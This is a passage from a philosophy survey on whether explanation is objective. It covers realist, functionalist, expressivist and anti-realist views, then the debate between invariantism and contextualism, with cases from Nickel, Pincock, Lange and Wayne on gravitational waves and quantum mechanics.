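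That last step is open to question. People chose the length of the metre to suit themselves, yet Everest would be just as high if they had chosen a longer unit. Similarly, if our interests determine only what the word "explains" refers to, the brakes explained the crash even in a world where nobody cares about control. People there who used the word differently would be talking about something else. Franklin-Hall considers a view of this kind, on which these people would be giving "shmexplanations". She counts it as realist only if it adds that they would be going wrong in some way. Her realism therefore requires more than that the world settles whether A explains B. A philosopher can deny that any standard passes the status test and still hold that the brakes explained the crash no matter who asks.

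### Causes as handles

*Anti-realists* in this debate deny that any standard passes both tests. Franklin-Hall describes three routes to that position. Relativists such as van Fraassen take one of them, denying that any standard passes the content test, because they think context helps determine what a correct explanation must be like. Their view has some appeal because every general definition of explanation has met with counterexamples, and scientists in different fields and periods have accepted different sorts of explanation.

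Those she calls *functionalists* accept standards that pass the content test, but think a standard is right because it serves our ends. She counts Woodward and the philosopher Peter Lipton among them, though she admits that the view is hard to attribute to anyone with confidence.

Lipton (2001), in *What Good is an Explanation?*, asked why causes explain their effects while effects do not explain their causes. A galaxy's motion away from us explains the red shift of its light, but the red shift does not explain the motion. He wanted to know the point of using the word "explain" this way, not just that we do. Effects can be just as informative as causes, since learning that arsenic is poisonous means learning what happens to people who eat it. Saying that causes bring about their effects does not help much either, if "bring about" just means "cause".

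Lipton suggested that causes explain because they can make the difference between an event happening and not happening. They are "handles" on events, since we could have prevented an event by changing one of its causes but not by changing its effects. We can't change a galaxy's speed, but if it had been moving at a different speed, its light would have shifted by a different amount. He thought the value of such handles might also account for our passion for explanation, even of things we will never control, much as an inclination to keep objects that might be useful can turn into stamp collecting.

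His examples support the idea that explanations cite what made a difference. If a fox kills a rabbit in a place full of foxes, the fox's movements caused the death, but another fox would probably have caught the rabbit anyway. The large number of foxes made the difference, and it seems to explain the death better than the one fox's movements do. Lipton applied the same idea to a case like Davidson's newspaper example, in which an event would have happened even if no report had mentioned its cause.

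None of this makes Lipton clearly a functionalist. He was "far from confident" about the proposal, and the usefulness of control was only one of four considerations he offered for it. More importantly, why we care about causes may not be what makes them explanatory. Sailors' need to find their way helps explain why people mapped the stars, but it does not determine where the stars are. Similarly, Lipton suggested at the end of the essay that looking for explanations helps us discover causes. This may be part of why the practice persists, but a functionalist must also claim that it makes our standard right. Hempel would have resisted that claim, because he regarded the wish to explain and understand as separate from practical concerns.

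### Would we have been right only by luck?

Franklin-Hall herself favours a third route, which relies on how philosophers find out what the standards are. They mostly do it by studying the explanations that scientists give. From this evidence, some have concluded that an explanation should cite every causal influence on an event, and others that it should cite only those that made a difference, or a special subset of those. Still others think it should cite a pattern that the event fits, either a local one or a broad one. Her argument, modelled on one that the philosopher Sharon Street gave about ethics, runs roughly as follows:

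1. If realism is true, the right standard does not depend on us, and as far as logic goes it could have been any of these or many others.
2. Our practice of explaining is a product of evolution and culture, which have no obvious connection with the right standard.
3. If our history had been different, our practice would probably have been different too.
4. So if studying our practice leads us to the right standard, that is a piece of very good luck.

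If we had been worse at gathering and processing information, we might have been content to fit each event into a local regularity. If mechanisms had been easier to discover, we might have insisted on the whole causal history. And if most people had thought like the system-builder Hegel instead of the cataloguer Pliny, we might have accepted only explanations that unify. An anti-realist can explain without appealing to luck why our practice fits the right standard, because on her view that standard depends on features of us that also shape our practice.

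A realist can reply that people learn standards of explanation from experience, as they learn other things. Franklin-Hall asks how this could work. One group might cite every causal influence on an event, while another cites only the difference-makers. Both groups may say only true things and find their own explanations satisfying.

Experience can rule out some standards. A community that thought falling barometers explained storms might try to prevent storms by tampering with barometers, and would fail. Experience seems much less able to favour one of Franklin-Hall's two groups over the other, because both could know exactly which causes made a difference. But then the groups may disagree only about which causes to call an "explanation", in which case neither needs luck to be right. The argument is therefore strongest against a realist who thinks there is a further fact about which group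 has the correct standard.

Another reply is based on *inference to the best explanation*, in which scientists accept the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain their evidence. Darwin argued for natural selection this way, and astronomers infer from red shifts that galaxies are receding. If such inferences generally succeed, perhaps scientists have been judging explanations by the right standard. Franklin-Hall notes that an anti-realist could answer that these inferences matter less to science than people think, or that they would have succeeded under other standards too. The second answer is plausible for similar standards. An astronomer who wants an explanation to include every causal influence and one who wants it to include only difference-makers will both conclude that a galaxy is receding.

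Metaphysicians have reached a similar impasse. Thompson (2025), in *Mind-Independence, Realism, and Reality*, discusses Theodore Sider's view that the world has an objective structure, which some words and concepts match better than others. Jared Warren objected that this structure cannot affect us causally, so our beliefs about it could be reliable only by accident. Heisenberg's and Schrödinger's versions of quantum mechanics, for instance, are mathematically equivalent but use very different concepts, and scientists' preferences between such theories depend partly on the mathematics they are good at. Sider holds that the success of our best theories is evidence that their concepts match the structure. Thompson answers that these theories might succeed because they suit minds like ours. Simple theories, for example, are easier to understand, but that is no reason to expect the world to be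 simple. She sees no way for either side to convince the other. Realists about causal explanation are in a better position, because we can often find out by experiment which causes make a difference.

The kind of anti-realism that relies most on the luck argument is close to traditional philosophy of explanation. Its defenders look for standards that do not mention us and may hold in every science. They are anti-realists only because they think that what counts as understanding for the human mind makes these standards right.

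### Hunt's expressivism

Realists and relativists usually both assume that we are describing something when we call a fact explanatorily relevant. Hunt (2022), in *Expressivism about explanatory relevance*, denies that this assumption is needed. He adapts *expressivism* from ethics, where it is the view that someone who calls murder wrong is expressing an attitude towards it, such as acceptance of norms that forbid it, rather than describing it. On his account, to judge that an answer is explanatory is to express acceptance of norms that permit us to be satisfied with it, and to judge it *very* explanatory is to accept norms that permit us to be very satisfied.

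These are norms about what *ought* to satisfy people, and people do not always react as they ought. A student may be dissatisfied with a good explanation, just as an audience may not laugh at a funny joke.

Following the philosopher Allan Gibbard, Hunt represents such judgements with pairs ⟨w, n⟩, where w is a way the world might be and n is a complete system of norms. In the case of the crash, w determines whether the brakes were defective, and Hunt allows that it may also determine whether the defect caused the crash. But whether that cause is a good answer to the question of why the car crashed depends on n as well as w.

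Hunt argues that we can make sense of science without facts about relevance. Skow disagrees with Lange about whether arithmetic is a reason why the mother cannot divide her strawberries evenly, and with Hempel about whether a law is a reason for the falling rock's speed. Scientists who took different sides would make the same predictions about strawberries and rocks and have the same control over them. Hunt thinks that if scientific explanation depended on describing relevance correctly, it should matter to science who is right. This does not refute realism, since a fact can be real without being useful. Hunt says he is not arguing against realism as such, and he aims only to remove one reason for it.

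Hunt also wants to avoid Kitcher and Salmon's objection to van Fraassen's account, that it lets anything explain anything. Scientists believe that the correct explanation does not depend on us, and Hunt wants his account to imply that they are right. He argues for this in two steps.

The first step is a *minimalist* view of truth, on which "It is true that greenhouse gases explain global warming" means only that greenhouse gases explain global warming. Anyone who accepts norms that permit the explanation can therefore call it true.

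The other step is to include norms about norms, such as the norm that what counts as relevant does not depend on what people think is relevant. If everyone came to accept that the positions of the stars explain Kennedy's death, then by the norms we accept now, that answer still ought not to satisfy them. Gibbard similarly holds that to think it is wrong to kick dogs for fun, whatever anyone thinks, is partly to plan not to do it even if one came to approve of it and lived among people who approved. On Hunt's account, someone who says "The correct explanation does not depend on us" is endorsing a norm of this kind. He can also interpret scientists who say they might be mistaken about what explains something as allowing that better norms might not permit the answer they now accept.

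If Hunt can say all this, it is hard to see what separates him from a realist. Philosophers call this the problem of *creeping minimalism*. They often solve it by pointing to differences in how realists and expressivists explain things, but Hunt prefers not to, because explanation is itself in dispute. He instead distinguishes what people say within an inquiry from what they say about it from outside. When geologists argue about what made India move so fast, they take the answer to be independent of them, and Hunt agrees. A realist philosopher may add that a relation of explanatory relevance in the world makes the answer correct. Hunt does not say this, but he need not deny it. He draws a comparison with mathematicians, who can prove theorems without deciding whether numbers exist in a realm of their own.

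The difference is real but small. Modest realists hold that the world determines which causes made a difference, and that "explains" is our word for citing them, so they don't need an additional relation of relevance either. If Hunt accepts that causes are independent of us, as he allows, he and the modest realist can agree about the brakes, the flagpole and the chalk on the cue ball. They disagree about whether we use "explains" to describe those facts or to endorse an answer that cites them.

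Hunt suggests that norms of explanation improve when they better serve prediction, control and agreement with observation. By this measure, physicists were right to stop explaining a stone's fall by its purpose. But if different norms would be right for beings with different aims, then whether our norms are right depends on our aims, and Hunt's position becomes a kind of functionalism. If he instead judges those beings by the aims of our science, one can ask why our aims should be the ones that lead to the right norms, which brings back the problem of luck.

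Hunt could reply that we can only judge by norms we accept, so there is no outside standard for us to match by luck. That reply is consistent, but it gives "does not depend on us" a weaker meaning than a realist wants. The phrase then expresses a policy of applying our norms to everyone, including people who reject them. Street has criticised the corresponding move in ethics, and Gibbard has defended it.

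### When one fact holds in virtue of another

The dispute extends to explanations in which one fact makes another the case without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Explanation* gives two examples: Socrates's cloak has a colour because it is green, and a vase is fragile because of its crystalline structure. No time passes between the cloak's being green and its having a colour, and no experiment could produce the first without the second. Realists who appeal to experience therefore have less evidence to draw on here than they do with causes.

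Kim held that a correct explanation reports an objective relation, such as causation, and many realists extend this idea to grounding. *Unionists* among them say that grounding is itself a kind of explanation, while *separatists* say that the explanation represents the grounding or gives information about it. In *In defence of explanatory realism*, Roski argues that one advantage of realism is that it allows explanation to be partly epistemic and dependent on context.

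The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows where such concessions might stop being realist. If a description of a table's particles is too complicated for anyone to understand, a realist can still say that it explains why there is a table. Someone who denies this because we cannot understand the description makes explanation depend partly on our minds.

Anti-realists accept that dependence. In *How to be an antirealist about metaphysical explanation*, Thompson (2023) summarises her account, on which an explanation consists of a question about what makes something the case and an answer to it. The answer must be true and must cite something on which the fact in question really depends, for instance as a whole depends on its parts. It must also be appropriate, which varies with what the person asking knows, understands and wants. Kristie Miller and James Norton go further. They require the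 explaining fact to necessitate the other, but also make the truth of the claim depend on the psychological dispositions of whoever evaluates it, so the same "because" claim can be true relative to one person and false relative to another.

Thompson also discusses the stricter view that nothing is an explanation until it has helped someone to understand. The obvious objection is that a brick that broke a window explains the damage even if nobody ever thinks about it. She replies for the anti-realist that "The window is broken because the brick hit it" can be true all along, but becomes an explanation only when someone uses it to understand the damage. An anti-realist who says this concedes most of what a realist cares about, since the "because" statement is true whether or not anyone understands it, and only when to apply the noun "explanation" depends on us.

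A different challenge is that even a relativist's theory seems to yield objective facts. One could in principle list what would explain what for every possible person in every possible context, and the list would be the same for everyone. Thompson thinks the anti-realist should grant this, but notes that each item still mentions a person. In Franklin-Hall's terms, the list fails the content test. If people contribute only the question, however, the list could mention questions instead.

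### Asking and answering

Lee (2024), in *The Pragmatics of Metaphysics Explanation*, argues that people need contribute only the question to an explanation. He opposes a sceptical argument that he finds in earlier work by Thompson and by Anna-Sofia Maurin. According to this argument, explaining is something people do and depends on their minds, while grounding is supposed to be independent of minds. Being justified in accepting an explanation therefore seems to give us no justification for believing that one fact grounds another.

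Lee replies that our interests help to determine what we ask, including the topic, the contrast class and the kind of answer we want, but it does not follow that they determine which answers are correct. If someone asks why diamonds are hard, one answer describes how they form and another describes their carbon atoms and crystal structure. The asker's interests determine which answer is wanted, but both answers report something objective. Even the contrast class does not depend on interests alone. If we ask why a basketball player passed to one teammate and not another, the alternatives are the people he could have passed to, which excludes someone on the other side of the world.

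The same reasoning applies to differences in understanding. A doctor may explain cancer to a layperson with a metaphor and to a colleague in technical terms, and Lee thinks both explanations can describe the same relation. Some people accept answers because they suit them, but he observes that we criticise this as motivated reasoning, which we would have no reason to do if interests could make an answer correct. This is a good reply to the sceptical argument as he states it, though Miller and Norton would deny that correctness is independent of the person judging.

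Lee also claims that contrasts can help us discover grounds, as Lipton thought they help us discover causes. To find out what makes a whale a mammal, we can ask why whales are mammals and squids are not. Whales have backbones and squids do not, but so do sharks, so adding sharks to the contrast class shows that a backbone is not enough. Adding more animals can bring us closer to what being a mammal consists in.

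The method can eliminate wrong answers, but it may not be able to identify the right one. Female mammals produce milk, and all mammals have three small bones in each middle ear. Both features distinguish whales from squids and sharks, but comparing whales with other living animals will not show whether either feature *makes* a whale a mammal or merely accompanies whatever does. If the question were about causes, an experiment could help decide between such candidates.

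## Whether a fully stated question has one right explanation, 2010 to 2026

If people contribute only the question to an explanation, as Lee holds, then the right explanation should not depend further on context once the question is fully stated. For example, the question "Why did the aluminium conductor warp in the heat when a copper one would not have?" specifies both the explanandum and its contrast class. According to *invariantism*, whether "B because A" is true depends only on A, B and the meaning of "because", where B includes any contrast the speaker has in mind. According to *contextualism*, it can also depend on other things, such as the aims of the people asking.

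Woodward gave an influential invariantist answer in 2003. As Wayne reports in *Scientific explanation and disciplinary goals* (2026), Woodward held that our knowledge and interests affect which questions we ask, but each fully specified question has only one correct answer. In the case of the conductor, the answer is that heat flows through copper much faster than through aluminium. Some explanations are deeper than others, but Woodward attributed this to differences in the contrast class, so on his view a deeper explanation answers a different question.

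### Does "because" change its meaning between subjects?

In *How General Do Theories of Explanation Have to Be?*, Nickel (2010) argued that at least one substantive condition on "because" is the same in every subject. He opposed two groups. Sceptics, among whom he counted van Fraassen, think that any truth can explain any other in some context. Moderates think that science, mathematics and ethics each have their own kind of explanation. Nickel pointed out that numbers don't cause anything, so anyone with a causal theory of explanation has to be a moderate and say that "because" requires one kind of connection when we talk about crashes and another when we talk about primes.

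Nickel began by observing that people accept "The moon appears there because it was at a certain place earlier", but not "The moon appears there because it will be at a certain place later", although astronomers can calculate its present position from either its earlier or its later one. He argued that the second sentence is false and not just odd to say, because its denial is perfectly acceptable and people don't believe the sentence, besides avoiding saying it.

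A sceptic or a moderate can reply that the second sentence is false only because context has supplied a relevance relation that excludes later events. Nickel therefore asked whether the relevance relation ever varies while the contrast stays the same. In his example, adapted from van Fraassen, a conductor on a space probe warps when a strong current passes through it in the earth's magnetic field. It would not have warped if either the current or the field had been absent. Someone who doesn't know what happened inside the probe will want to hear about the current, while someone who knows about the current and knows that probes are seldom in magnetic fields will want to hear about the field.

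Nickel concluded that both answers were true all along, rather than each being true only in its own context, and that the contrast fixes the relevance relation. We can combine the answers in one sentence and say that the conductor warped both because of the current and because of the magnetic field. Nickel considered whether the context shifts halfway through this sentence, since such shifts do happen. If someone says that Adam ate the apple because Eve offered it to him, we naturally take the contrast to be one that makes this true. But a listener can resist by saying, "That's not true. After Eve gave him the apple, he might have juggled it." Nobody can similarly resist the combined sentence by insisting that the conductor warped only because of the current.

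The current and the field are both physical causes, so this is an easy case for him. Van Fraassen's porch light is harder, because one answer concerns wiring and the other concerns people's plans. Yet "The light is on because the switch is closed and because we're expecting visitors" also sounds true. A father who wanted to know about the visitors can call the first half unhelpful, but he can't truthfully deny it.

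Nickel then looked for contrastive questions with answers from different subject areas. Sue knocked on a door, rather than not knocking, because she wanted to go inside, and also because it would have been rude not to knock. After someone entered "2 + 2 =", a calculator showed 4 rather than another number because of its wiring, and also because 2 + 2 = 4. If the contrast fixes the relevance relation, both answers to each question must bear the same relation to what they explain. That relation can't be causation, since arithmetic causes nothing. Nickel inferred that causal theories fail even for events that have causes.

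He did not say what the shared relation is. He also left open whether the standards for a *good* explanation vary with the situation, so his argument concerns only the truth of sentences with "because".

### A charge of circularity

Díez, Khalifa and Leuridan replied in *General Theories of Explanation* (2013) that Nickel had given no good reason to believe in a substantive condition that holds in every subject. They called a condition substantive if it can make a "because" sentence false even when both of its parts are true. For example, John Hinckley shot Ronald Reagan, and Reagan died 23 years later, but he did not die because Hinckley shot him.

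Their main objection is that Nickel argued in a circle. The combined sentence about the conductor shows that both answers are true in some context, but not that this context supplies the same relevance relation as the contexts in which people give each answer separately. There could be three relations, one for the current, one for the field and one for the combined sentence. To rule this out, Nickel would have to assume that contexts with the same contrast and the same verdict share a relevance relation, which is close to what he wanted to prove.

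Díez and colleagues are right that the example proves less than Nickel needed, and they do not claim to refute his principle. But Nickel had anticipated part of the objection, noting that even if the relation might differ between contexts, the sceptic has no reason to believe that it does. One relation is enough to account for what people say about the conductor, so a sceptic who posits three needs evidence for the other two.

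Their objections to the other examples are stronger. If Sue neither knew nor cared that it was rude not to knock, the rudeness does not explain why she knocked. If the calculator was faulty and showed 4 by luck, arithmetic does not explain what it showed. The fuller explanation in Sue's case is that she believed not knocking would be rude and did not want to be rude. In the calculator's case, it is that the wiring follows the rules of arithmetic. Both explanations in each pair then come from the same subject, psychology for Sue and engineering for the calculator. Even if psychology and ethics did share a relevance relation, physics might not share it.

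Díez and colleagues also doubted that explanation is always asymmetric. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a fixed amount of gas. They held that, for a gas in equilibrium, we can explain the pressure by the temperature and volume, and can equally explain the temperature by the pressure and volume. They raised a similar doubt about whether the moon's earlier positions explain its present one. Someone comparing Newton's dynamics with Kepler's description of the orbits might say that the earlier positions only describe the moon's path.

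Shaheen (2017) answered both points in *Explanatory Pluralism and Philosophy of Language*. The comparison with Kepler changes the context, and the original sentence about the moon's earlier position is no longer acceptable there. So the comparison can't explain why people ordinarily accept that sentence and reject the one about the moon's later position.

The gas is a counterexample only if we can assert both explanations together. Shaheen argued that we can do so only with a pause before each "because", as in "The pressure is P, because the temperature is T", followed by the reverse. With the pauses, the sentence means roughly that we can infer the pressure from the temperature and the temperature from the pressure. In "He likes her, because he brought her moss", the moss is likewise evidence that he likes her, not the reason he does. This is Hempel's distinction between asking why something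 is so and asking why anyone should believe it.

The physics of gases supports Shaheen. If someone heats a sealed steel flask, the pressure rises because the temperature rises. If someone pushes down the handle of a bicycle pump with the outlet blocked, the air gets hotter because they compressed it. The same gas law holds in both cases, but the right explanation depends on what happened to the gas, not on who is asking.

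Shaheen's argument restores the asymmetry of "because", but not Nickel's single relation. Shaheen thinks the word is asymmetric because it expresses relations such as causation and grounding, or relations based on them. He even holds that it has two senses, a causal one and one derived from it by metaphor, which we use for metaphysical explanations. But he denies that anyone has found linguistic evidence that the word has a separate meaning for each subject.

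### Different kinds of contrast

In 2018 Pincock set out a form of invariantism on which there are several relevance relations, but context does not determine which one applies. He holds that explanations explain contrastive facts, such as the fact that a conductor warped instead of keeping its shape, and that the kind of contrastive fact determines what can explain it. Pincock can therefore agree both with Nickel that the contrast fixes the relevance relation and with Díez and colleagues that the relation differs between subjects.

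Van Fraassen's porch light example tests this view, because he held that the two conversations share a contrast and differ only in the relevance relation. An invariantist of Pincock's sort has to say that the father is asking about a different fact in each conversation. On this reading, he asks in one why current is reaching the bulb rather than not reaching it, and the answer is a physical cause. In the other, he asks why somebody switched the light on rather than leaving it off, and the answer is that person's reasons.

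The porch light provides evidence for two kinds of fact besides people's acceptance of two kinds of answer. Without such evidence, one could object that the theory only renames the relevance relation and doesn't explain why people accept those answers. Suppose a fault in the wiring lit the bulb. We could still ask why current is reaching the bulb, but the question of why somebody switched it on would have no answer, because nobody did. These are different questions, since only one has a false presupposition. The same test works for van Fraassen's tower. If a builder's mistake had made the tower 175 feet high, we could still ask what made it that high, but not why somebody chose that height.

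The view also limits what can explain what. Astrological influence could be a relevance relation only if the stars could explain some kind of contrastive fact, and wanting an astrological answer does not create such a fact. Nickel had criticised Kitcher and Salmon for moving too quickly from the premise that nobody would accept the astrological explanation of Kennedy's death to the conclusion that it must be false, since a sentence can be true even if nobody would say it. Pincock's view avoids this problem because it excludes the explanation based on what Kennedy's death depends on.

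Some philosophers think that scientific practice varies too much for any such scheme. In *How is the Ideal Gas Law Explanatory?*, Woody (2013) discussed a *functional perspective*, which she developed in a 2015 paper. It shifts attention from the relation between explanans and explanandum to what explaining does for a scientific community. According to AcaWiki's summary of the later paper, *Re-orienting Discussions of Scientific Explanation*, shared patterns of explanation largely distinguish one scientific discipline from another. The ideal gas law describes no mechanism, but scientists find it explanatory partly because it provides a framework for reasoning about gases and connects descriptions of a gas in bulk with descriptions of its molecules.

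An invariantist can accept much of this evidence, because disciplines that study different facts will favour different patterns of explanation even if every fact has a fixed kind of explanation. When someone heats a sealed flask of gas from 300 to 600 kelvin, the change in temperature and the gas law together explain why the pressure doubles rather than triples. The motion of the molecules explains a different fact, why gases obey this law rather than another. An invariantist can less easily accept that a shared pattern helps to *make* an answer explanatory. But teaching students to reason in a certain way doesn't show that the answers they reach are correct, since Aristotle's followers also shared a pattern of explanation and some of their explanations were wrong.

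Explanatory practice can differ even when the question is the same. Jansson (2014), in *Causal Theories of Explanation*, acknowledges that causal theories avoid many of the counterexamples to Hempel, since the asymmetries and irrelevances in explanation often seem to match those in causation. But she argues that these theories have trouble accounting for disagreement about what explains what.

Leibniz objected that Newton's theory of gravity, with its attraction across empty space, does not explain why the planets keep to their orbits, and he demanded an account in which bodies push on one another. He and Newton's followers were answering the same question, since otherwise they would have had nothing to argue about. A causal theorist can say that they disagreed about causes, because Leibniz denied that bodies could act on each other across empty space. This reply fails when people agree about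 all the causes and still disagree about what explains, as Lange and Skow do over the mother's 23 strawberries. An invariantist can say that one side in such a dispute is wrong, but then needs a reason other than causation for saying which.

### Wayne's constrained contextualism

Wayne defends what he calls *constrained contextualism*, a position between Woodward's and van Fraassen's. He argues that whether something is a genuine explanation can depend partly on how well it serves a scientific community's other goals, such as prediction, intervention and understanding. Two communities that share a theory and use the same models may therefore rightly have different standards of explanation.

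Besides Woodward and van Fraassen, Wayne criticises philosophers who let explanation depend on high-level theory but on no other feature of the context. In later work, for example, Jansson holds that the difference between copper and aluminium explains the warping because a more general law licenses the inference in such cases. Lange holds that some quantities can explain an event only if they are *natural*, that is, if they enter as a single unit into an explanation of the law involved. A seesaw's centre of mass can explain why the seesaw tips, because the centre of mass enters as a unit into the expression for gravitational potential energy. The centre of mass of a group of charged particles does not explain how they move under electromagnetic forces, because it does not enter as a unit into the laws that govern them.

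**Archimedes' principle.** A fluid pushes an object upwards with a force equal to W, the weight of the fluid that the object displaces. Physicists can derive this in two ways:

- *From pressure*: Water pressure increases with depth. For a block of height h and horizontal area a, the pressure on the bottom exceeds the pressure on the top by ρgh, where ρ is the density of the water and g is the acceleration of free fall. The net upward force is therefore ρgha. Since ha is the volume of the block, this is the weight of the displaced water, or about 20 newtons for a two-litre block.
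- *From energy*: When the block rises by a distance x, an equal volume of water in effect sinks by x and loses potential energy Wx. The upward force of the water on the block is therefore W.

In the first derivation, W is only a product of density, volume and g, while in the second it enters as a unit. Lange concludes that W is natural and can help explain the force on a block even in hydrodynamics, where scientists work with pressures.

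Wayne objects that Lange makes the status of an explanation in hydrodynamics depend on a separate part of physics. It would be strange if Archimedes' principle had only predicted buoyant forces, not explained them, until physicists developed the law of energy conservation in the mid-nineteenth century. Wayne argues instead that the principle explains in hydrodynamics because it lets people work out the effects of interventions (doubling the weight of the displaced water would double the force), and intervention is one of the field's goals.

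This is a reasonable objection to Lange, but it doesn't support contextualism. Doubling the weight of the displaced water would double the force whether or not anyone wanted to control anything. Woodward would say that this dependence is why the principle explains, and Wayne himself uses Woodward's theory to defend the principle as explanatory. Engineers value the explanation because they want control, but the explanation doesn't seem to need that goal to be correct. Wayne also doesn't describe a second community that accepts the same physics and rightly denies that the principle explains.

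**Gravitational waves** are ripples in spacetime, which scientists first detected in 2015. Most come from pairs of black holes or neutron stars that spiral together and merge. Physicists traditionally model the waves with the *post-Newtonian* method, which divides spacetime into a zone near the pair and a zone far away, approximates Einstein's equations differently in each, and matches the results at the boundary. The calculations become extremely complex as precision increases. In 2006 Walter Goldberger and Ira Rothstein introduced an alternative, *effective field theory*, which borrows techniques from particle physics and treats gravity as a set of fields at different length scales. Within months, physicists used it to reproduce results that had taken years to derive with the older method.

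The newer models represent black holes as point particles and give them quantum-like properties. Both are impossible in general relativity, the theory the models are supposed to apply. Wayne earlier concluded that post-Newtonian models can explain gravitational waves but the newer models only predict them. He now thinks this was too strict, because many physicists treat the newer models as explanatory. Rafael Porto, for example, wrote that they often provide "a deeper and more systematic understanding of the dynamics". Wayne suggests that the newer models explain because they serve the goal of understanding. They use techniques that also work in fluid dynamics and the physics of solids, and they let physicists reason about a system without calculating everything from first principles.

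Wayne's account of how physicists received the models is not entirely consistent. He writes that physicists celebrated the 2006 work for its explanatory insights, but also that most of them first regarded the models as tools for calculation. If the second description is right, either the models became explanatory as the community's standards evolved, as Wayne thinks, or physicists came to see that the models had been explanatory from the start.

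Wayne's third case, from quantum mechanics, contrasts the Copenhagen interpretation with the pilot-wave theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm. In a simplified account, he says that supporters of both used the same formalism and evidence. The Copenhagen group wanted prediction and, where possible, understanding, and explained phenomena by unifying them under a few principles, above all the Schrödinger equation. The pilot-wave group wanted to know about unobservable particles and explained phenomena by deterministic physical processes. Wayne argues that neither standard of explanation is mistaken, because each suits its community's goals.

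### What keeps the view from allowing anything

Wayne recognises that his view might seem to let a community make an argument explanatory simply by deciding that it is. He therefore adds three constraints:

- Only the established epistemic aims of science can affect what counts as an explanation. These include prediction, accurate representation, intervention, realism and understanding, but not winning funding or public support.
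- An explanation must be consistent with the mathematics and empirical content of the relevant high-level theory.
- The content of the explanation must show how it serves the goal. It isn't enough for a community to assert that it does.

These constraints exclude astrology, but the second raises a problem for Wayne's own example. If the newer gravitational models rest on assumptions that general relativity rules out, it is unclear how they can be consistent with that theory. Wayne could say that only their mathematical results need to agree with it. But the older models' results agree with it too, so the constraint would no longer capture what he had thought was wrong with the newer models.

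The philosopher Angela Potochnik argues that the aims of science often conflict, so success with one tends to inhibit success with others. For instance, a model that isolates the factor that made the difference may explain well but predict badly, because it omits other details that affect the outcome. If success at explaining rarely comes with success at other goals, those goals can't determine what explains.

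Wayne answers that how often aims conflict is an empirical question. Woodward describes many cases in which the same knowledge of causes lets scientists explain, predict and intervene. Inference to the best explanation, where it works, also connects explanation with knowledge of unobservable things. Wayne limits constrained contextualism to cases where aims align, and he doesn't claim that they usually do.

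This adequately answers the claim that aims almost never align, but alignment doesn't establish contextualism. If the same features make an argument both explanatory and useful for intervention, the argument may be useful *because* it explains. Wayne needs the argument to be explanatory at least partly because it is useful, so that it would stop being explanatory in a community that lacked the goal of intervening.

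### One question or two?

Invariantists can try to redescribe each of Wayne's cases as two communities answering different questions. This partly works for quantum mechanics. Suppose electrons pass through two slits and build up a striped pattern on a screen. On the pilot-wave theory, an electron's starting position explains why it landed on the left rather than the right. On the Copenhagen interpretation, that question has no answer, like the question of why one uranium nucleus decayed and its neighbour didn't.

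But both groups also explain why the electrons form stripes rather than two plain bands, and here they answer the same question. They disagree about what the world contains, because the pilot-wave theory says that each electron follows a definite path and the Copenhagen interpretation does not. If electrons have no such paths, then paths don't explain the stripes, however much a community values realism. An invariantist should therefore say that the pilot-wave explanation is correct only if its account of the electrons is true, and doesn't need to claim that the two groups are answering different questions.

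One might ask why a particular pair of black holes produced a gravitational wave of this shape rather than another, or why the shape depends on so few features of the black holes. The post-Newtonian models seem better suited to the first question. The newer models show which features matter at each length scale, so they seem better suited to the second. Someone could know the answer to the first question but not the second, so the distinction between them isn't arbitrary.

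Physicists may not recognise the division, however. They use both methods to calculate the same waves, and Porto's claim about understanding "the dynamics" isn't restricted to the second question. An invariantist could reply that the newer models make physicists more skilled at reasoning about the waves without giving them another explanation. Wayne accepts that explanation and understanding don't always occur together, so he can't dismiss this reply. But accepting it means setting aside what some physicists say about their own work.

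Redescription also causes a problem if invariantists use it too freely. If every difference between communities counts as evidence of a hidden difference in their questions, no case could count against invariantism. Leibniz and Newton's followers would never have disagreed about gravity, and Aristotle's followers would never have been wrong about motion. To avoid this, an invariantist needs independent evidence that there are two questions. Such evidence might be that the questions have different presuppositions, as with the porch light, or that each group accepts the other's answer once somebody spells the questions out. Without such evidence, the invariantist has to say that at least one group is mistaken.

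Wayne's view has a similar problem. If each community is right by its own standard, a physicist who says the newer models explain the waves and one who says they don't may both be correct, and they have no more reason to argue than two people who each say "I am hungry". Wayne once denied that the newer models explain. He now says his earlier argument left something out, not that it was correct for a community with different goals.
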